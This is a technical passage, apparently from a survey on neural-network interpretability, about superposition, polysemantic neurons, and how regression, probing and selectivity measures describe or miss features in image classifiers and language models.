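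Superposition forces some neurons to respond to more than one feature. Every represented feature must affect at least one neuron, so when there are more features than neurons, at least two features must share a neuron.

However, polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition. The rotated neurons in the previous section are one example, since their feature directions stay at right angles. Features can also come to share a neuron by accident. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and noise or pressure towards sparse activity could then preserve the arrangement. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes this arrangement as stable, even though the network does not need it to perform well.

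Sometimes a neuron only looks polysemantic. One that is active on recipes, furniture instructions and court procedures may seem to have three meanings, though all three are lists of steps. Another may respond to both river banks and savings banks just because the word is the same, a confound that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines in language models. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on which texts a researcher samples and how finely they divide concepts, as *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out. Shi and colleagues give another reason for caution, citing Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns in the texts that most strongly activated random directions about as often as in those that most strongly activated actual neurons.

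#### Coloured shapes

Mixed selectivity and superposition can also occur separately. Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023) discusses four codes for coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989 to illustrate the range from local to distributed coding in the brain. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off.

| Code | Neurons | What activates one neuron | Mixed selectivity for colour and shape? | Superposition? |
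|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One object, such as a red circle | Yes | No |
| Semi-local | 8 | One colour or one shape | No | No |
| Semi-distributed | Fewer than 8 | Several colours or several shapes | No | Yes |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary set of objects | Usually | Yes |

Each neuron in the local code has one clear meaning, but the code still has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because the red-circle neuron responds only when both the colour and the shape match. In the semi-distributed code, neurons A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square. Neuron A helps represent several colours but does not respond to shape, so an experimenter who treats colour as one variable would call it purely selective.

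The local code also makes probe results hard to interpret. A linear probe can detect red perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red objects. If all objects are equally common, each of these neurons also has a tuning coefficient of 0.25 for red. Yet Olah argues that this code has no red feature, only features for particular coloured shapes.

Superposition leaves less room than the local code for representing combinations of features. Four on-off neurons have 16 patterns, and the dense code uses all of them for single objects, so it has none left for a red circle next to a blue square. Conversely, four features that can occur in any combination need all 16 patterns, which leaves none for additional features. Olah therefore sees superposition and free combination as competing uses of the same space. A network can have some of both if most combinations are rare, which is the sparsity condition.

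### The cost of mixing

This condition fails in many neuroscience experiments because every task variable has a value on every trial. In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, Orhan and Ma (2014) calculated how well a decoder can recover two stimuli that are always present together. They studied this case because many cortical neurons respond to a pair of objects with roughly a weighted average of their responses to each object alone.

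In the simplest version of their model, two neurons respond to stimuli s₁ and s₂ as

r₁ = ws₁ + (1 − w)s₂ + noise

r₂ = (1 − w)s₁ + ws₂ + noise

With w = 1 there is no mixing. With w = 0.8, the decoder has to compute (0.8r₁ − 0.2r₂)/0.6 to recover s₁. If the noise in the two neurons is independent, the variance of this estimate is 1.9 times as large as without mixing. With w = 0.6 the factor is 13. With w = 0.5 the two neurons carry the same mixture, so no decoder can separate the stimuli.

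Orhan and Ma then simulated populations of thousands of neurons with bell-shaped tuning and realistic noise. Going from no mixing to equal mixing always increased the variance more than halving the neurons' responses or doubling their noise variance did. Mixing did the most damage when the stimuli were similar, and for some pairs it reduced accuracy by several orders of magnitude. Orhan and Ma suggest that this is why attention mainly selects one stimulus instead of just strengthening responses or reducing noise.

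Mixing caused problems in this model because the neurons could have only non-negative weights, which made their mixtures too similar. With weights (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons mix the stimuli equally, but the variance is the same as without mixing. Random mixing with negative weights also worked very well in large populations. If an animal needs only the average of the two stimuli, neurons that compute an average are ideal.

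*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, 2020) studied a different kind of mixing, in which neurons respond to combinations of variables. Populations with this mixing led to far fewer decoding errors than populations without it, even with the same number of spikes. The earlier XOR example shows why. With two pure cells, the closest conditions are 2 units apart, or 2.45 if the responses are scaled up to match the total squared activity of the three-cell code. Adding the product cell puts all four conditions 2.83 units from each other, so noise is less likely to cause one to be mistaken for another.

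Orhan and Ma assumed that both stimuli are always present and considered only unbiased or linear decoders, so their results do not show how much superposition impairs decoding. In superposition, most features are absent at any moment, and a nonlinear decoder can use that fact to remove interference.

### What regression on named features leaves out

The moving-dots task has four main variables, so the coefficients of N units form an N-by-4 matrix that describes the variables' linear effects on the population. A few product terms can cover the nonlinear mixing.

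Under superposition, the corresponding matrix is W, and the researcher can name only a few of its columns. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 10,000 independent features, each either 0 or 1, and each feature's column of W is a random direction of length 1. About ten features are active on any input. A neuron's weight on a feature is then typically about 0.03 in size, and an average feature accounts for one ten-thousandth of the neuron's variance. A regression on 20 named features would have an R² of about 0.002. With enough data, all 20 coefficients would be accurate and many statistically significant, even though the 20 features explain almost none of the neuron's variance.

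The population is much more informative about a named feature than a single neuron is. Since the features are independent, the 1,000 coefficients for one feature form its direction w_j. Projecting the activity onto this direction gives about 1 when the feature is active and about 0 when it is not, plus interference with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A threshold at 0.5 would therefore almost always correctly identify whether the feature is active. The first step of TDR, which collects one variable's coefficients from all neurons, can thus find a feature that is nearly undetectable in each neuron.

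R² can be misleading even in this case. A bound in Shi and colleagues' survey implies that linear readouts of these features can have an average R² of at most m/d, or 0.1. Each feature is active on only one input in a thousand, so its variance is tiny, while the interference is present on nearly every input. A linear prediction cannot filter out this interference as the threshold does.

Real features are correlated, so omitting some from a regression can bias the coefficients of those included. Suppose 100 omitted features each have a slope of 0.1 when regressed on an included feature, and the neuron's weights on them are about 0.03 with random signs. Omitting them typically shifts the included feature's coefficient by √100 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.03, which is as large as the coefficient itself. This is one reason to use methods such as sparse autoencoders, which learn directions without a list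 of variables.

Some neurons may still have simple descriptions. In the toy networks, the most important features often had their own dimensions, while less important ones shared dimensions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* points to a possible parallel in the brain, where cells selective for faces recur across individuals and species, which may mean that some prominent features reliably get dedicated neurons. If a language model has such neurons, a coefficient on the right variable could account for most of their activity.

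## Tests on trained networks whose computed features are known

Without a list of a language model's features, researchers cannot check directly whether a regression on its neurons has found the important ones. They can check this in a network they train to compute features they choose. The toy models of superposition and the recurrent network of Mante and colleagues allowed such checks, but neither could show whether features that matter equally to a network's output are equally prominent in its activity.

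In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to study this question. The networks had to output several independent features of each input separately. Each feature determined exactly one output, so all the features had the same role once computed. In nearly all experiments, the outputs were over 95% accurate for every feature on new inputs.

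To measure a feature's prominence, the researchers regressed every neuron in a layer on it. If the feature has a variance of 1, its share of the layer's variance is

R² = (b₁² + b₂² + … + b_N²) / (var(r₁) + var(r₂) + … + var(r_N))

where bᵢ is the tuning coefficient of neuron i and rᵢ is its activity. If prominence reflected a feature's role, all features would have similar shares.

### An easy feature and a hard one

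In the simplest experiment, each input was a list of zeros and ones, and the network had four hidden layers. The easy feature was the value of one entry in the list. The hard feature was 1 if an odd number of four other entries were 1, and 0 otherwise. The remaining entries were noise. The researchers analysed the last hidden layer, where the difficult part of the computation is over and both features need only a linear readout.

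In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a network learned an easy feature and a hard feature perfectly, but the easy one explained over 50% of the layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%. Since R² depends on squared coefficients, a typical coefficient for the hard feature was about a third as large as one for the easy feature. Most neurons responded to the easy feature, and it tended to explain more of the variance even in neurons that carried information about the hard feature. A researcher who labelled each neuron by its largest coefficient could therefore miss one of the two features the network computes.

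PCA had the same problem. The first two components separated the inputs by the easy feature alone, and each easy feature the researchers added to the task pushed the hard one into a later component. When they kept only the first two components of the activity, the network's output was perfectly accurate for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. The network needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature.

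The small coefficients still identified a direction that the network used. Adding a large enough multiple of the hard feature's coefficient vector to the activity, or subtracting it, reversed the network's answer for that feature on every input without changing its answer for the easy feature. The same method worked for the easy feature but required a larger change in activity. This makes sense because the readout can compensate for a weak signal with large weights, which also make the output more sensitive to changes in that direction.

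### Why the hard feature took up less variance

One cause was the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance that this feature explained kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The other cause is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. The table shows two pairs of neurons that compute the XOR of x and y. XOR is the first neuron minus the second in network A, and the sum of the two in network B.

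| x | y | XOR | A: x or y | A: x and y | B: x but not y | B: y but not x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four neurons are used only to compute XOR, but if the four input patterns are equally common, a regression on XOR explains just a third of each neuron's variance. A regression with a separate term for each input pattern explains all of it. When Lampinen and colleagues ran this fuller regression on the hard feature's 16 input patterns, a large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first. So the two causes together account for the gap in this experiment. However, the fuller regression requires knowing in advance which inputs matter.

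The table also illustrates a problem with comparing networks. B's neurons predict only a third of the variance in A's, because A responds identically to (0, 1) and (1, 0) while B responds identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Neuroscientists often measure how accurately one brain's activity predicts another's, take that as the limit on how well any model could do, and treat the unexplained variance as noise. Lampinen and colleagues warn that some of this "noise" may be computation that the two brains carry out differently.

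They found a similar effect with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how similar a network's responses are for every pair of inputs, then correlates these similarities with another network's. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not even look particularly similar to each other.

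### Other tasks and architectures

Lampinen and colleagues also trained small transformers, including some that answered questions about sentences from a simple English grammar. Just before the output, the identity of a noun explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural, apparently because identity had more possible values. In transformers trained on strings of letters, features that came earlier in the model's answer generally explained more variance than those that came later.

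Features present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. The researchers suggest that networks learn common features sooner, but part of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. A feature that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.09 if it is present in 10% of inputs and 0.25 if it is present in half of them. The rarer feature would therefore explain less variance even if both features changed the neurons by the same amount.

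Simple features did not always explain the most variance. In image classifiers without shortcut connections between layers, colour explained the most. In ResNets, which have such connections, shape explained more than colour, although the networks learned colour first. Adding other objects to the images reversed this result, so that colour explained more than shape. With some combinations of training algorithm and dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, the hard feature also explained slightly more variance than the easy one by the end of training. Correcting a regression for these biases would therefore be difficult in a network whose features are unknown.

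A feature that accounts for more of the variance in a network's activity can have more influence on what a system learns next. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the networks' activity to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if both features were highly predictive.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

*Representation biases* also describes a more extreme separation between representation and computation. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. A scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 does this with whole numbers. One chooses a secret odd number p and encrypts a bit m, which is 0 or 1, as

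c = m + 2s + pq

where s is a small random number and q a large one. To decrypt c, one divides it by p and checks the remainder, which is even for 0 and odd for 1.

Suppose p is 101. Then 714 = 1 + 2×3 + 101×7 and 409 = 1 + 2×2 + 101×4 both encrypt 1. Their sum, 1,123, leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101. Since 12 is even, it decrypts to 0, which is 1 XOR 1. Their product, 292,026, leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd and decrypts to 1, which is 1 AND 1. These two operations are enough to build any logical computation, although a full scheme needs an extra step to stop the random part from growing too large.

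Changing the bit changes c by only 1, while the random part can change it by hundreds or thousands. So a regression of c on the bit would have an R² close to zero, and a linear probe would also fail, even though the result of the computation depends on the bit. A system can therefore compute with a variable that neither regression nor a linear probe can find, but this is not evidence that trained networks do so. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar practical limits may push brains and networks towards simpler representations.

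### The same features in different mixtures

Networks can also look different because they store the same features in different directions. In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represented three features with directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose another network reverses the direction of feature 3, from (−0.5, −0.87) to (0.5, 0.87). Each feature on its own still produces a distinct pattern in both networks. But if the features are independent and have equal variance, a linear regression on the original neurons explains 78% of the variance in the new network's first neuron and only 33% of the variance in its second.

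*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* derives the general result. If two networks represent the same list of features f as W_a f and W_b f, their RSA score is approximately

tr(G_a G_b) / √(tr(G_a²) · tr(G_b²)), where G = WᵀW

and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The features themselves drop out of the formula, and only their directions matter. If the directions in the two networks are random and unrelated, the score is roughly the number of neurons divided by the number of features, provided there are far fewer neurons than features. Two networks that each store the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons would score about 0.1. Linear regression gives similarly low scores.

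In simulations, networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than networks that shared all of them but represented them with fewer neurons. The features were often still recoverable. When there were enough neurons for the number of active features, a decoder trained on the true feature values brought the regression score back to nearly 1. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained only on the neurons' activity recovered much of the lost score.

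The study then compared pretrained image models, whose true features are unknown. For most pairs of layers, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activity better than its raw neurons did. This is weaker evidence of superposition than the simulations provided, because the SAE features might have predicted better even without superposition. The SAEs had twice as many features as there were neurons, and they were trained partly to reconstruct the other model's activity.

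The simulations imply that a neuron's tuning coefficients may not carry over to another network with the same features. If a researcher finds a "plural neuron" in one model but not in another, the second model may still represent plurals, with features mixed differently across its neurons.

### Training class selectivity up or down

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, used an earlier and more direct test of whether tuning matters. Instead of measuring the tuning that a network happened to learn, they changed it during training. They studied image classifiers, and defined a unit's class selectivity as

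SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activity for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. The numerator is simply the unit's tuning coefficient for its preferred class. A unit that averages 6 for its preferred class and 2 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.5.

They then added the units' average selectivity to the training objective, either as a penalty or as a reward. This avoids two weaknesses of ablation. If several units carry the same information, removing one may have little effect even though the network needs that information. Ablation also cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units.

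Penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, from 51.6% to 53.6%, while average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Accuracy returned to its original level when selectivity reached 0.12, and it dropped further when selectivity fell below about 0.10. For ResNet20 on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, a 2.5-fold reduction in selectivity did not lower accuracy, and a 20-fold reduction lowered it by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested on ResNet18, and a strong reward lowered it to about 25%.

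A network could have avoided the penalty by spreading its selectivity across units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest possible selectivity. These sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had not just spread their selectivity across units. However, in the last two convolutional layers the highest possible selectivity barely changed, so the units there could together still separate the classes well.

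These results show that strong class tuning in single units wasn't necessary in these networks. An ordinary network may still use the tuning it has, because the penalised networks may have learned a different solution. The index also gives a low score to a unit that carries some information about many classes.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) later found, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, that the penalty's effect depends on when it starts. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty did lasting damage to accuracy if it was applied from the beginning, but had little effect if it started after the first pass. In the trained network, removing the most selective units did less harm than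 removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more harm in the last layers.

Ranadive and colleagues also summarise a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), which tested networks on altered images. Less selective networks were more robust to naturalistic changes but less robust to changes designed to cause errors.

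### From small networks to language models

Results from small classifiers may not carry over to language models. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were tiny, their features were independent and their tasks depended little on context. However, they found larger gaps in deeper networks, and they cite a study by Fel and colleagues that found broadly compatible patterns in ResNets trained on ImageNet. But in that study simpler features also tended to matter more to the network's decisions, so variance may be a better guide to importance in some realistic networks than in the controlled experiments.

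*Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart in language models to the selectivity experiments. It builds on *Learning from Emergence* (2023), which proposed that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer neurons dedicated to a single feature. Wang and colleagues penalised such units while training Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by about 2% in relative terms. This evidence is modest because the models received only a tenth of their usual training, and on one four-choice test they all scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The penalty also acted on the output of whole transformer blocks, which has no strongly privileged basis, rather than on MLP neurons.

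In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) made the opposite recommendation. They found no consistent relation between model size and dedicated neurons, and reported that training on human preferences made neurons in the earlier layers of GPT-2 models more dedicated. But they inferred this from the neurons' input weights and biases, and did not test what the neurons responded to. The two studies measured different things, and neither settles whether language models benefit from neurons with a single meaning.

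Variance in a language model is easier to measure than to interpret. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used an SAE to examine how a transformer keeps track of names in a sentence. All the SAE's features together explained 99.7% of the variance at the position where the model gives its answer, while the 15 features the researchers had linked to names explained 30.7%. The variance those 15 features left unexplained might matter for the same task, for other tasks or for nothing. A researcher could find out which in a network whose features are known.

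Small networks provide counterexamples, and one is enough to refute a general rule such as "a feature that explains little variance plays a small part". We can also measure how many real features a method misses in these networks, but we can't infer from them how often regression misses important features in a language model.

Interventions on a language model only partly fill this gap, because researchers usually intervene on features that regression or PCA has already found. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong push along one feature can override another that normally contributes to the same behaviour. They recommend first describing the system's behaviour thoroughly, then looking for parts that the known features don't explain. In the simplest experiment, removing the easy feature's direction would leave the answers about the hard feature unchanged, which would show that something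 else in the layer produces them.

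## Tuning and probing measured in language-model neurons

Researchers who describe neurons in a large language model must choose the variables themselves and then test each description on new text. Some neurons follow a simple variable very closely. It is harder to tell how common these neurons are, because most studies search for the best examples.

### Four ways to describe a neuron

The simplest description is the neuron's correlation with a label:

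r = cov(n, x) / (sd(n) · sd(x))

Here n is the neuron's activation, x is the label and sd is the standard deviation. The correlation r is the tuning coefficient after both quantities are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and r² is the share of the neuron's variance that a straight line explains. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) used r to find neurons that track the number in prompts such as "The number is 17". They chose the best neuron using some of the numbers and tested it on the rest. Across 17 language models, its correlation on the held-out numbers ranged from 0.68 to 0.98, so a straight line explained 46% to 96% of its variance.

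If the label is a category, one can instead rank all inputs by the neuron's activation and check whether the inputs in that category come first. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) did this in Llama 3 8B with 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each about one of five traits. The sets of neurons that scored best for different traits overlapped far less than expected by chance. The method partly guarantees this, because if a neuron's activation is highest for the statements about one trait, it cannot also be highest for those about another.

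A sparse probe predicts the label from the activations, like any other probe, but it can use at most k neurons. It classifies a token as having the feature if

b + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w_k n_k > 0

With k = 1, the search returns the single neuron that best separates tokens with the feature from tokens without it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* applied this method to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models and scored each probe with

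F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and the recall R is the share of tokens with the feature that the probe finds. Some single neurons were active almost only in French text, in code written in the language Go, or in US patent documents.

A neuron can have a high F1 score for a wrong label. One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. The rest was section headings. Suppose a collection of texts has 1,000 title tokens, 1,500 heading tokens and a million others, and a neuron is active on exactly the titles and headings. A test set with all the title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens would contain only one or two heading tokens, so the neuron's precision for titles would be above 99%, compared with 40% over the whole collection.

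Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, predict a neuron's activity from several concepts at once:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

Oikarinen and Weng predict a neuron's activity with a weighted sum of P(c|x), the probability that concept c is present in input x. The weights are tuning coefficients. They call this the inverse of a linear probe. A model trained on images and text estimates the probabilities for thousands of candidate concepts. Sparse regression then produces a shortlist, and a search adds concepts one at a time until it reaches ten or the fit stops improving enough. They tested the method only on image models. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the neurons' actual activity on held-out images, compared with 0.19 for the best method that gives each neuron a single label.

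A description can also be a phrase in ordinary language. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 read excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and write a short description of what they had in common. GPT-4 then used only the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts, and the score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. A stricter score puts the guesses into the model in place of the real activations:

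score = 1 − D(guesses) / D(average)

D(guesses) measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the guesses replace the neuron's real activations, and D(average) measures the change when the neuron's average activation replaces them. The score is 1 for perfect guesses and 0 for guesses that do no better than the average. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that this score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation.

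OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. More than 1,000 descriptions had a correlation score of at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In layer 10 the average score was 0.147, although the test excerpts for each neuron included some that strongly activated it.

### Number neurons in 17 models

Wu and colleagues found their number neurons while auditing four reported parallels between language models and brains. They wanted to know which depended on how researchers had measured them. The models came from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma) and had 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters.

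In a ranking of neurons by linear correlation with the numbers 1 to 40, all the top neurons were monotonic, meaning their activity only rose or only fell as the number increased. Many number neurons in animal brains instead have bell-shaped tuning, which a linear ranking misses because the best-fit line through a curve that peaks in the middle is almost flat.

Wu and colleagues therefore ranked the neurons again by how well a quadratic curve predicted their activity:

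n = a + bx + cx²

The researchers fitted the curve to either the even or the odd numbers, tested it on the others, and kept the 30 best neurons in each model. They counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the quadratic peaked between 5 and 36 and explained at least 15 percentage points more of the neuron's variance than a straight line did. Bell-shaped neurons were common among the top 30 in most models outside the Qwen family. Among all well-fitting neurons, not only the top 30, the researchers found hundreds or thousands of bell-shaped ones in every model.

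The neurons might have been responding to particular digits instead of quantities. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote each number in digits ("17") and as a word ("seventeen") and correlated each neuron's two tuning curves. The table shows the range of results in each family and covers all well-fitting bell-shaped neurons.

| Family | Models | Bell-shaped share of top 30 | Correlation between digit and word curves |
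|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |

A correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 between a neuron's curves in the two formats is weaker evidence of tuning to quantity than it looks, because random neurons' curves correlated at 0.30 to 0.51 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models. The bell-shaped neurons exceeded this baseline by a wide margin in Phi but only modestly in Ministral 8B, the smaller Mistral model. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron with a peak near 18 had almost the same curve in both formats, with a correlation of 0.96. Most of the bell-shaped neurons therefore seem to carry some information about quantity, mixed with information about how the number is written.

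The held-out test for the curves was also fairly easy. Since 18 lies between 17 and 19, any smooth curve that fits the odd numbers tends to fit the even ones too. The test rules out many accidental fits, but it does not show how the neuron responds to 400, or to 17 in a sentence about someone's age.

Wu and colleagues also worked out what the best code would be if a model had to place all numbers on a single scale. Let φ(x) be the position of number x on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p(x) be how often x occurs. If the noise is the same everywhere, neighbouring numbers are easier to tell apart where φ is steep. The best scale then maximises

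∫ p(x) log φ′(x) dx, subject to ∫ φ′(x) dx = 1

The solution is φ′(x) = p(x), which spaces common numbers farther apart. If the frequency of a number is proportional to 1/x, φ(x) grows with log x, so the best scale is monotonic and compresses large numbers. This result concerns a scale for the whole population, so it does not rule out bell-shaped tuning in individual neurons.

Only one of the four parallels held in every model and did not depend on a choice of method. Linear probes on the residual stream predicted the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from their names, with an R² between 0.43 and 0.68 on held-out cities. With shuffled labels, R² was close to zero. Wu and colleagues point out that this test doesn't require selecting neurons or intervening, so it avoids the errors they found in the other three.

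### Selectivity for concepts and languages

The audit also covered neurons that seem to respond to a concept such as Paris or Einstein. A common measure of their selectivity is

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the neuron's average activity with and without the concept, and σ is the standard deviation within each group. In a representative model, the most selective neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences that Wu and colleagues had used to choose them, but only about 2 on new sentences. For several concepts, the result on new sentences was worse than for the pseudo-concepts that served as a control. If activity is normally distributed, the best threshold misclassifies about 0.1% of sentences when d′ is 6 and 16% when it is 2.

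We should expect such a drop when we pick the best of many neurons using only a few sentences. Suppose 5 sentences mention a concept and 10 do not. A neuron unrelated to the concept has a 1 in 3,003 chance of being more active on all 5 than on any of the other 10. Among 300,000 unrelated neurons, about 100 would pass this test by luck. Testing the chosen neuron on new sentences corrects for this search, but an ordinary significance test on the original sentences would not.

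Wu and colleagues then clamped the activity of the most selective single neurons at a fixed value while the model wrote. This made the text worse without introducing the concept. Adding a direction in the residual stream worked better. They computed this direction by subtracting the average residual-stream vector for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about the concept. The result is a list of tuning coefficients, like the population axes that TDR starts from. When they added a moderate amount of the Paris direction to Llama 3.1 8B, a story about a woman drinking her morning coffee gained a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. A larger amount made the model repeat "Paris" over and over.

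The apparent effect of model size on this steering depended on the method. When the researchers added the raw direction at a fixed layer, the steering effect seemed to grow steadily from the smallest Qwen3 model to the one with 14 billion parameters. But the same setting shifted the residual-stream vector by 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. The researchers then set the strength as a fraction of that length, and chose the layer and strength using other concepts. With this method, steering worked at every size, and its effect increased by an estimated 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). Because the interval includes zero, it remains unclear whether larger models are easier to steer.

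The last test involved ablating neurons that seemed to specialise in Chinese or English. The researchers used 44 matched sentences in each language, 32 for choosing the neurons and 12 for testing. They ranked neurons by the average size of

n · ∂L/∂n

where L is the model's prediction loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron's activity went to zero. Removing the top Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. Removing the top English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

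Wu and colleagues repeated the test in nine models, this time ranking neurons by how much more active each was in one language than in the other, which is essentially its tuning coefficient for language. The effect was now significant in seven of the nine models for Chinese and in seven for English. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, though by these counts the asymmetry disappeared. A researcher who used only one ranking could have drawn a false conclusion about how the models handle the two languages. Under the first ranking, the combined damage from the two ablations was greater in the targeted language in all 17 models.

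### Neurons that recur across models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* starts from neurons that appear in more than one model, rather than from a label. The study ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of models and correlated every MLP neuron in one with every MLP neuron in the other. It counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match. The language models came from the Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families and had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

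Larger models had more shared neurons, but these made up a smaller fraction of the total. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as N^α, where N is the total number of neurons and α was between 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the fraction that are shared falls by 60%. In Pythia-160M, 2,672 of the 36,864 MLP neurons, or 7%, had a match in GPT-2. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number of matches did not grow steadily with network size.

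To measure selectivity, the researchers compared each neuron's output weights with the vector that the model uses to score each possible next token. This gives one cosine similarity c per token, and the measure is the excess kurtosis of these similarities:

K = mean of (c − c̄)⁴ / sd(c)⁴ − 3

K is zero for a normal distribution and large when the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average K of the shared neurons rose with model size, while that of the other neurons stayed near zero. K describes the tokens that a neuron promotes or suppresses, so it doesn't directly describe the text that activates the neuron. However, the kurtosis of the neuron's input, just before the nonlinearity, showed a similar trend in Pythia.

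The matching procedure itself favours selective neurons. Suppose two neurons carry the same feature plus unrelated interference, and the feature's variance is s times that of the interference in both. Their correlation is then

s / (1 + s)

which is 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.9 for s = 9. Neurons with one dominant feature are therefore easier to match, so a gap in selectivity between shared and other neurons is unsurprising. The widening of the gap with model size is more informative. The researchers explain it with a model in which a larger network can give its most important features cleaner neurons, while an even larger number of minor features remain in superposition.

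The average activity of one shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B was enough to identify JavaScript functions almost perfectly in a collection of code that the researchers had not used to choose the neuron. They first searched the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, for shared neurons whose strongest activations came from text related to JavaScript, and chose the most active one. They then used its average activity to pick out JavaScript functions from a separate collection of code in six programming languages. This achieved an F1 of 0.98, as good as asking the same model to name the language. A neuron that looked similar in the Pile but had no match in another model scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random selection. The result for the shared neuron is a single case, and the neuron was carefully chosen.

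A fixed label can also fit worse in larger models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found that some features, such as facts about people, had a dedicated neuron only in larger models, while parts of speech changed little with model size. Other features may split as models grow, so that a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, although each would be more selective.

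### Coherent examples from random directions

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer was most active for those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it was most active for sentences that began with a date and described an event. In novels, it was most active for sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

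In a fuller test, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The samples were small, so the rates for neurons and random directions could plausibly differ by as much as 20 percentage points either way, but both are clearly higher than the rate for random sentences.

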